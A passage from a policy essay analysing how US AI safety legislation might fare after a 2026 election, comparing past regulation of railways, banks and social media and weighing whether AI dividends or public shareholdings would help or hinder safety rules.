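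A bill needs a majority in both chambers and, in practice, 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Hashim estimated the morning after the election that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 in the House. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to end debate. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. If he does neither while Congress is in session, it becomes law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

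The new Congress meets in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. Hashim expected it to pass a strong law within a few months, partly because the defeat might change Trump's mind and companies were softening their opposition. That is possible, but Trump gains from signing only if he wants credit for the law more than he minds giving Democrats a victory. Committees can call witnesses and issue subpoenas without his signature, so hearings could keep the issue in the news even if no bill passes.

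### How much unequal gains contributed

Local burdens explain the ballot measures best. The measures limit land, electricity, water and tax incentives for data centers, and voters gave reporters matching reasons for supporting them. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) also identifies a wish for local control. High prices strengthened the complaint about electricity because the cost of living was already voters' main concern.

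Accidents are a better explanation for the federal safety bills. The September letter bases its argument on loss of control, whistleblowers and companies' lack of openness, and it never mentions profits or fortunes. None of the three bills' main provisions would redistribute money. Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that perceived danger predicts support for regulation also supports this explanation.

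Democrats won both chambers in an election dominated by prices and an unpopular president, which gave power to people who had promised AI rules. If Republicans had won Congress, the same incidents would be much less likely to lead to a strong law in 2027.

The timing is also evidence against a large role for AI fortunes. Nvidia and the other technology giants had been making enormous gains for several years before data centres became a national issue in 2026. Anthropic's record share sale came two weeks after the election, so it cannot have influenced the vote.

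Unequal gains still had some influence, mainly on whom people blamed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the Democrats' campaign committee suggested messages about AI and data centres in almost half of the key House races. These focused particularly on Republicans who had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for developers, which is a complaint about who pays and who profits. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters ask who would benefit from a rapidly changing economy, though he thought they were angry mostly about losing control of their lives. Buchanan's respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on, and Americans resent insurers and drug companies for their profits as well as their products.

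Most likely, unequal gains made the anger stronger and gave it a target, but did not start it and had little effect on what the safety bills contain. This conclusion rests on timing and on what people asked for, because no survey has measured how much each cause contributed separately.

### Whether anger at data centres produces safety rules

A ban in Granville, Ohio does not make a model safer. If the next county accepts the project, the developer trains the same model there a few months later, with the same safety tests, if any. Mamo pointed out that some parts of the country want the investment, and a company can also build abroad. Local bans are most likely to move construction elsewhere when few places have them.

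Statewide limits would be harder to avoid. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three of the busiest states for construction, as PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of planned growth in American capacity, according to Hashim. A shortage on that scale could slow frontier development, which would give regulators more time but would not help them judge whether a model is dangerous. Companies short of computing power might also cut safety research before they cut training.

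Anger at data centres is more likely to help safety law indirectly. Kingdon described *spillovers*, in which success on one issue improves the chances of a related one because politicians learn that acting on the first wins votes. Trahan makes this argument when she treats the ballot results and exit polls as a mandate for federal AI rules. She has a bill to promote and may be reading too much into the votes, but politicians act on what they believe voters meant. A member of Congress who has seen 40 of 41 measures go against the industry has less reason to fear its donors.

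The spillover could also fail if Congress passes a popular law that makes data centres pay for their own electricity, tells voters that it has dealt with AI, and does not regulate the models themselves. Kingdon's account suggests that policy windows often close this way.

### Railways, banks and social media

Americans have turned against concentrated industries before, with very different results. The table compares three cases on the same points.

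| | Railways and trusts, 1887–1911 | Banks, 2008–2018 | Social media after 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | High: one railway on many routes, trusts in oil and sugar | High: a few banks too large to let fail | High: Facebook and Google |
| Visible losers | Farmers and small shippers | Millions who lost jobs or homes | Few at first, later teenagers and their parents |
| Trigger | A court ruling in 1886 | The crash of 2008 | Russian interference and the Cambridge Analytica scandal |
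| Delay | About 16 years after the first state laws | 22 months | No general law in eight years |
| Durability | Weak at first, strong after 1906 | Mostly survived, partly loosened in 2018 | Little to repeal |

Farmers hated the railways because many could ship their grain on only one line, and it charged more for a short trip than a rival route charged for a long one. Midwestern states began to regulate rates in the 1870s. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders, which left most long-distance traffic unregulated. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission the next year and passed the Sherman Act against monopolies in 1890.

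Both laws were weak for years. The railways won 15 of the 16 rate cases that reached the Supreme Court between 1887 and 1905, and in 1895 the court refused to break up a trust that controlled nearly all American sugar refining. Continued public anger, helped by Ida Tarbell's exposé of Standard Oil, brought stronger rules. Congress gave the commission real power over rates in 1906, and in 1911 the court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil.

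The banking law came much faster. The crash hurt millions of people within months, and the public bailout made it obvious who had been rescued. President Obama signed the Dodd–Frank Act in July 2010, with higher capital requirements for large banks, yearly stress tests and Warren's consumer agency. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. The largest banks stayed under those rules, so most of the law survived. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, failed in 2023 with $209 billion in assets.

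The social media industry was concentrated and had scandals, but few laws followed. Mark Zuckerberg testified before Congress in 2018 after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. In the eight years after the 2016 election, Congress passed a narrow law on sex trafficking and a law to force the sale of TikTok, the second motivated mainly by concerns about China. The Senate passed a children's safety bill by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. Both parties were angry at the platforms but disagreed on the remedy, since many Democrats wanted them to remove more falsehoods and many Republicans wanted them to remove less. Users also liked the services and paid nothing for them.

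All three industries were highly concentrated, so concentration cannot explain why the results differed. The stronger laws came where many people had lost money and Congress could agree on a remedy. The railway case also shows that unequal gains matter most when one remedy can address both the unfairness and the harm. Railways profited by overcharging farmers for freight, so limiting rates addressed both, whereas the unfairness and the danger in AI need separate remedies.

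The disputes over AI data centres in 2026 resemble those over the railways, because residents can see what they pay and to whom. The politics of frontier models is still closer to that of social media, with frightening incidents, popular products and no losses on the scale of the 2008 financial crisis. Unlike with social media, though, the three federal bills largely agree on the remedy, which is an advantage. Three cases are far too few to establish a firm rule, and Congress worked very differently in 1887.

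### How industry regains influence

After a law passes, the dispute moves from Congress, where voters may be paying attention, to an agency, where few voters are watching. Most regulatory statutes leave the hard decisions to officials. A law may prohibit models that pose an unacceptable risk, but someone in the Commerce Department has to decide which tests to run, what score counts as failure and who is qualified to judge. The agency publishes a draft rule for comment, meets the affected companies and issues a final rule, which the companies can challenge in court.

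Dodd–Frank required almost 400 such rules. Three years after the law passed, regulators had finished only about two-fifths of them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Banks could afford to send lawyers to every meeting, but the voters who had been furious in 2009 were not reading draft rules about derivatives. In 2013 The New York Times reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to loosen one of the law's limits on derivatives. Congress passed the change in December 2014 as part of a spending bill needed to keep the government open, and few voters are likely to have noticed.

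In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He also expected it to become friendlier to the railways as it aged, much as Bernstein later described. Renewed public attention can reverse this process, as the stronger law of 1906 shows, but that law came almost two decades after the commission was created.

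The AI bills would leave several openings of this kind. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent organisations to evaluate models, and the task force wants developers to hire their own auditors. An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before 2008, when banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities that later collapsed. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not need the developer's business, but they might be lenient in the hope that the developer will later hire them at several times their salary.

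Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it was signed, giving companies another chance to weaken it. If Trump signed it in April 2027, those measures would begin in October 2028, a few weeks before a presidential election. Until then, developers could press for narrower definitions, a smaller budget or a further postponement, all of which attract less attention than a vote to repeal the law.

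Companies can also try to shorten the period when strong regulation is possible by offering a weaker law while the public still wants action. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft federal bill could do this, since a Congress that had just passed one AI law would be slow to pass another. Hashim considers the bill much weaker than even the original FRONTIER Act. Anthropic could fairly answer that a modest law can be strengthened later, as the railway law was, but that depends on the public becoming angry again.

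State laws offer some protection against a weak federal agency. The Supreme Court had barred states from regulating interstate railroad rates before Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, so when the commission proved weak, nobody else could regulate them. All three AI bills would leave stronger state laws in force. A developer that gained too much influence in Washington would still have to satisfy regulators in California, New York and Illinois, which is one reason companies are likely to ask for preemption again once public attention fades.

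## Whether sharing the gains would make regulation easier

Politicians could respond to anger about AI fortunes by giving everyone a share of them. Taxing AI profits would leave companies with less profit to protect from regulation and less money to spend opposing it, and people who receive some of the gains may be more willing to trust those who govern AI. But payments could also reduce the anger that pushes politicians to regulate, and citizens who live partly on AI profits would have a reason to oppose rules that lower those profits.

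If the public took half of all AI profits, each of the five firms in the earlier example would lose $1 billion from the safety law instead of $2 billion. Under the contest model, which is only a rough guide to what companies would do, their chance of blocking the law would fall from 80% to 67%. The other $5 billion of losses would fall on whoever received the public's half. If it were split among 130 million American households, each would lose about $38, which is too little for anyone to hire a lobbyist but perhaps enough to affect some votes. If the government kept the public's half, it would have more at stake than any of the firms.

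### A household with an AI dividend

Suppose a safety rule cuts AI profits, and the yearly dividends households receive from them, by 10%. It also lowers a household's yearly chance of losing $50,000 in an AI accident by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $50 a year on average. A household gains on average if its dividend is below $500, since it then loses less than $50. It would therefore support the rule if it received $300 and lost $30, but oppose it if it received $1,000 and lost $100.

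A household with no dividend supports the rule too, since it gains $50 and pays nothing. So if households act purely out of self-interest, a dividend can only reduce support for the rule. It could help regulation only by weakening companies or increasing trust.

The break-even point depends heavily on what people believe about the danger.

| What the household believes the rule does | Value per year | Break-even dividend |
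|---|---|---|
| Lowers the chance of a $50,000 loss by 0.01 points | $5 | $50 |
| Lowers it by 0.1 points | $50 | $500 |
| Lowers it by 0.5 points | $250 | $2,500 |
| Lowers by 0.1 points the chance of a catastrophe that the household values at $5 million | $5,000 | $50,000 |

No realistic dividend would persuade a household that held the last of these beliefs to oppose the rule. A catastrophe might also end the dividend. If it did, the rule would be worth another $20 a year to someone receiving a $1,000 yearly payment, which is worth about $20,000 today at a 5% discount rate. However, estimates of catastrophic risk differ by factors of a hundred or more, and nobody can correct them by experience. People who think the risk is close to zero would oppose the rule for a very small dividend.

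### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into its Permanent Fund and has sent residents a yearly payment since 1982, according to the Watson Institute's *What if we just give people money?*. *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* explains that the payment was partly meant to create a constituency for sound management of the fund.

Alaska's oil fund dividend created a constituency for the payments. In 1999, 83% of Alaskan voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on the state budget. Quartz's *Alaska shows even people in the most conservative states prefer a basic income to lower taxes* reports a later survey in which 90% of voters wanted the money to go to all full-time residents. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments and sponsored the survey, found no major differences across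 the political spectrum. When Governor Bill Walker halved the dividend in 2016, he lost much of his support. The next governor won office by promising larger payments, then cut university funding and other services. An AI dividend could compete with an AI regulator for funding in the same way.

It is much less clear that the dividend made Alaskans defend the oil industry. Polls have usually found that large majorities of Alaskans favour drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, while other Americans are more likely to oppose it. But oil also supplies well-paid jobs and much of the state's revenue, so many Alaskans would favour drilling even without a dividend. Voters rejected higher taxes on oil companies in 2014 and 2020, but the companies heavily outspent their opponents both times.

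Alaskans also supported tough rules once they had seen the danger, even though each resident received an $873 oil dividend in 1989. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground that March and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The legislature raised oil taxes within months, and the next year it required shippers to prepare for much larger spills.

The design of the dividend may explain some of this. The fund invests in shares, bonds and property around the world, and for decades the state based the payment on average earnings over five years, so a rule that slowed drilling would barely have changed the next cheque. Alaska is therefore good evidence that people defend a dividend, but we can learn little from it about a dividend that rises and falls with a single industry's profits.

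Evidence conflicts on whether the payments made people more politically active. After they began, turnout in Alaska's November elections rose relative to predictions based on other states' turnout, and the increase lasted for nearly twenty years. Mahdavi (2019), in a preliminary draft, compared people who happened to receive their money just before an election with others, and found signs that receiving it then made people less engaged. Higher turnout would help a large, unorganised public against the companies, which would benefit if people disengaged.

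### Payments to communities that accept a risk

Offering people money can also make them less willing to accept a danger. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, reports a survey of people in a Swiss village where the government was considering storing nuclear waste. About 51% said they would accept it. When the interviewers added that parliament would pay every resident thousands of francs, 25% did, and a higher offer changed almost nobody's mind. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee think the payment replaced a sense of civic duty with a deal that residents thought was bad. The offer was hypothetical, but the result suggests that AI companies could offend the public by appearing to pay for permission.

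Ownership may work better than compensation. Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen's *Does community ownership affect public attitudes to wind energy?* (2010) found that people on the Scottish island of Gigha, where residents owned the wind turbines, viewed wind energy more favourably than people in neighbouring Kintyre, where developers owned them. The study compared only two places, so other differences between them could explain the result.

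Experience with data centres is less encouraging for companies. Loudoun County in Virginia has one of the world's largest clusters, and it collects so much tax from them that it has cut the rate for homeowners. Its board still ended developers' automatic right to build more in March 2025. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to protect other customers from higher bills and not to ask for local property-tax breaks. Voters still backed limits on data centres almost everywhere that November. Even a successful payment would remove only one source of anger at AI companies.

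### Shares and votes in an Israeli election

The best experiment on asset ownership and politics is Jha and Shayo's *Valuing Peace* (2019). About six weeks before Israel's 2015 election, they randomly assigned 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish voters $50 or $100 of investments, mostly Israeli or Palestinian shares or vouchers to buy shares, and gave the other 309 nothing. Each week the investors saw the latest prices and could trade up to a tenth of their holdings, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision. Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate surveys so that participants would not guess the study's purpose. Only one participant mentioned the election when asked what researchers could learn from the study.

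Parties that favoured peace talks won 31% of the votes in the investor group and 25% in the control group. Parties sceptical of peace talks won 31% in the investor group and 36% in the control group. The first difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the second is borderline statistically significant.

Peace talks tend to raise share prices in the region, so the investors might simply have voted for their own profit. Jha and Shayo tested this by making a third of the group cash out before the election, when the result could no longer affect their holdings. Their votes shifted at least as much as those of the other investors. Owning $50 of assets also had almost as large an effect as owning $100. They conclude that following the market made people think more about the economic cost of conflict. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later.

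The experiment therefore suggests that even a tiny stake can change people's political views by changing what they pay attention to. This could weaken support for AI safety rules. The Israelis watched a market that rose when peace seemed more likely, whereas Americans with AI shares would have watched prices fall in November 2026 because investors expected regulation. They might conclude that safety rules threaten the economy. A serious AI accident could lead them to the opposite conclusion, but accidents are rare, while shareholders can see prices every day.

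The kind of asset people own would matter too. Jha and Shayo expected a weaker effect from large stakes in companies that profit from conflict, and most of their participants held bank, telecoms or broad index investments. By the same reasoning, shares in the whole economy should make people care more about AI accidents than shares in AI developers alone would. The study also cannot rule out that larger stakes would make people vote for their own profit, and an AI dividend of $1,000 a year would be a far larger stake than a single gift of $100.

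### What companies and lawmakers have proposed

Senator Bernie Sanders made the largest proposal. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales. A public fund would hold the shares. It could not sell them, but it could spend 5% of their average value each year. Sanders expects the fund to provide about $1,000 a person at first, plus money for housing, health care and education.

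Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion, Tom's Hardware reports. Five percent of that is $350 billion, which matches his estimate. But he said the money would come from dividends, and the fund would own only half of the shares. The companies would therefore have to pay out about $700 billion a year, more than two and a half times Nvidia's yearly profit at its current rate, and many of them have no profits to distribute.

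If they could pay, an average household would receive about $2,600 a year, five times the break-even dividend in the example. Sanders would address this problem by attaching votes to the shares. A board of seven, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use those votes to stop developments that harm the public. The LPE Project, a legal scholars' site, makes the same argument for collecting the tax in shares instead of cash. Yet the board that could vote to delay a model would also be responsible for a very popular dividend, and a president who wanted fast growth could choose its members.

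The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. In August a congressional report warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). It will expire in January unless a member reintroduces it, but the new Democratic majorities may be more interested.

OpenAI has discussed a much smaller plan. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that the company might give the government 5% of its shares and hoped other developers would do the same. The talks were preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The Next Web (2026) put the stake's value at about $42.6 billion. A fund that paid out 5% of that value each year would give each household about $16, and a rule that cut the payment by a tenth would cost each household $1.60. Few voters would oppose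 a safety law over that amount. The government would have more to lose, because it would own the whole stake. It was also already deciding that summer when OpenAI could release its most powerful models.

President Trump likes the idea of public shareholdings. He said in June that the public would become "very rich" if companies gave something back, and that "it'll make it very popular", Fortune (2026) reported. He seems to see sharing as a way to win support for the industry, which should worry people who want stricter rules.

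Anthropic's economic framework of June 2026 sorts its proposals by how bad unemployment becomes. Anthropic (2026) wants every American to have an investment account now, starting with young people and workers in exposed jobs, and would let donors fund the accounts with shares in AI companies. If unemployment reached about 10%, it would support rules on how fast firms replace workers, provided the rules applied to everyone. For worse unemployment, it lists taxes on AI use, wealth funds and a basic income, but says it is not ready to advocate any of them. CTV News reported that Anthropic had floated a "digital dividend" funded by taxes on the sector, but in the framework this is only one item on that list, which Anthropic takes from the economist Ioana Marinescu.

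Economists have focused on the tax system. Anthropic cites Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood on the problem that the United States taxes wages more heavily than capital, so it would collect a smaller share of national income if AI moved income from workers to owners. In proposals Anthropic gathered from outside experts, the tax scholar David Gamage suggested closing a gap that lets large partnerships avoid company-level tax, and taxing firms based on where their customers are. These reforms would raise money from AI companies without giving anyone a dividend that depends on AI.

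Of these proposals, only the investment accounts have become law in some form. A 2025 act gives each American child born from 2025 to 2028 an account with $1,000 invested in funds of American shares. About a third of a typical fund is in companies exposed to AI, so each child starts with roughly $330 in those companies.

### Who gains and who becomes dependent

The last column of this table is a judgement based on the example and studies above, because nobody has tested these policies against one another.

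| Instrument | Who receives the money | Who comes to depend on AI profits | Likely effect on safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on all company profits | The general budget | Nobody very much | Small |
| Tax on AI profits alone | The budget or chosen programmes | Programmes that the tax funds | Some pressure for lax rules |
| Fund of AI shares that pays a dividend | Every citizen | Voters and the fund's board | Strong pressure if the dividend is large |
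| Government shareholding | The government | The government that regulates | A conflict of interest even if the public gains little |
| Company pledge | Whoever the pledge names | Recipients, once payments begin | Almost none until then |
| Payment from general taxes | Whoever qualifies | Nobody directly | May calm anger, but gives no reason to oppose rules |

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes the best-known pledge. A company would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, for example those above 1% of the world's economic output. That threshold is now roughly $1.2 trillion a year, about five times what Nvidia earns. Signing costs a company little today, so the pledge is feasible but barely weakens the company's reasons to resist regulation. No frontier developer appears to have signed one.

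Companies can also change their pledges once a lot of money is at stake. In 2019 OpenAI capped the returns of its first investors at 100 times their money and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares instead.

### Money in place of oversight

Critics suspect that companies offer to share their wealth to avoid control. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some called OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, argues that a public fund may simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition. An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the 5% offer looked like a "political move" to please the administration.

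The timing of that offer supports the suspicion less than it seems to. News of it came days after Washington had delayed an OpenAI model, but Altman had first raised the idea with the administration early in the year, according to The Next Web. A 2025 chip deal is better evidence. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences, so money did help them get past a restriction that existed for security reasons.

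Some companies have proposed both sharing the gains and regulating AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents its economic framework alongside a proposal to let the government block dangerous uses of AI, and calls them "two sides of the same challenge". OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". But neither company's plans make sharing the gains conditional on regulation, so Congress could pass the popular economic measures and postpone the regulation.

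Payments that calm the public may hurt the prospects for safety rules less than critics fear. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment suggests that people support these rules mainly because they think AI is dangerous, and a dividend does not make AI safer. Payments would do more damage if they ended the campaigning that keeps politicians paying attention to AI, because AI companies are most likely to get their way when few people are following the issue.

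### Bargains that include both

A single law can require companies both to pay and to take safety precautions. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required new tankers to have double hulls, made polluters liable for more of the damage and financed a cleanup fund with a tax of five cents a barrel. Tighter safety rules did not reduce what victims could claim, because the payments depended on the damage rather than the industry's profits.

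An AI law could copy this by taxing large developers' computing power to fund support for workers who lose their jobs, and by requiring outside tests before release. Unions might then campaign for a testing rule that they would otherwise ignore. The law could state that neither the tax nor the testing rule takes effect without the other, to stop companies from accepting one and fighting the other. But then a court that struck down the tax would also end the tests.

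Lawmakers could instead compensate the companies, as recommended in the research on emission permits. But this would be very hard to defend in public when each of Anthropic's founders is worth more than $20 billion.

### Keeping voters and regulators independent

The simplest protection is to invest the public's money widely. Suppose AI companies make up 15% of a fund, and a safety rule cuts the value of those shares by 10%. A $1,000 dividend then falls by $15, instead of the $100 it would lose if the fund held only AI shares. The household in the example therefore supports the rule. Even with a third of the money in AI, it loses only $33. Zuckerman notes that Norway's oil fund owns shares in thousands of companies and pays no dividend to individual citizens. Sanders's fund could not diversify this way because the bill would forbid it to sell.

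Diversification has limits, since the sell-off of AI shares in November 2026 pulled down the whole American market. Basing the payment on an average over several years, as Alaska did, would keep a sudden fall like this from cutting people's cheques while Congress was debating a bill. Congress could avoid the problem altogether by fixing the payment in advance and funding it from general taxes, though taxpayers would have to cover the cost in a bad year.

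Regulators also need to be kept separate from the government's financial stake in the industry. Until 2010, the US Minerals Management Service both collected billions of dollars a year from offshore drilling and enforced the drilling safety rules. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the government split the agency so that the officials who collected the money no longer policed safety. If the United States takes shares in AI companies, it could likewise give them to a trustee outside the Commerce Department, where all three federal bills would put the AI regulator. The trustee would have no say over AI releases, and the regulator would be funded by a fixed yearly charge that did not rise with the companies' profits.

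In Alaska, citizens' councils keep watch on the oil industry even after public anger about a spill fades. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 provided for these councils in Prince William Sound and Cook Inlet and required the industry to pay for them. Fishermen, towns and Native communities choose the members of the Prince William Sound council, which hires its own experts to check tankers and spill plans. A similar council for AI would cost a few million dollars a year, less than Anthropic and OpenAI together now spend on federal lobbying.
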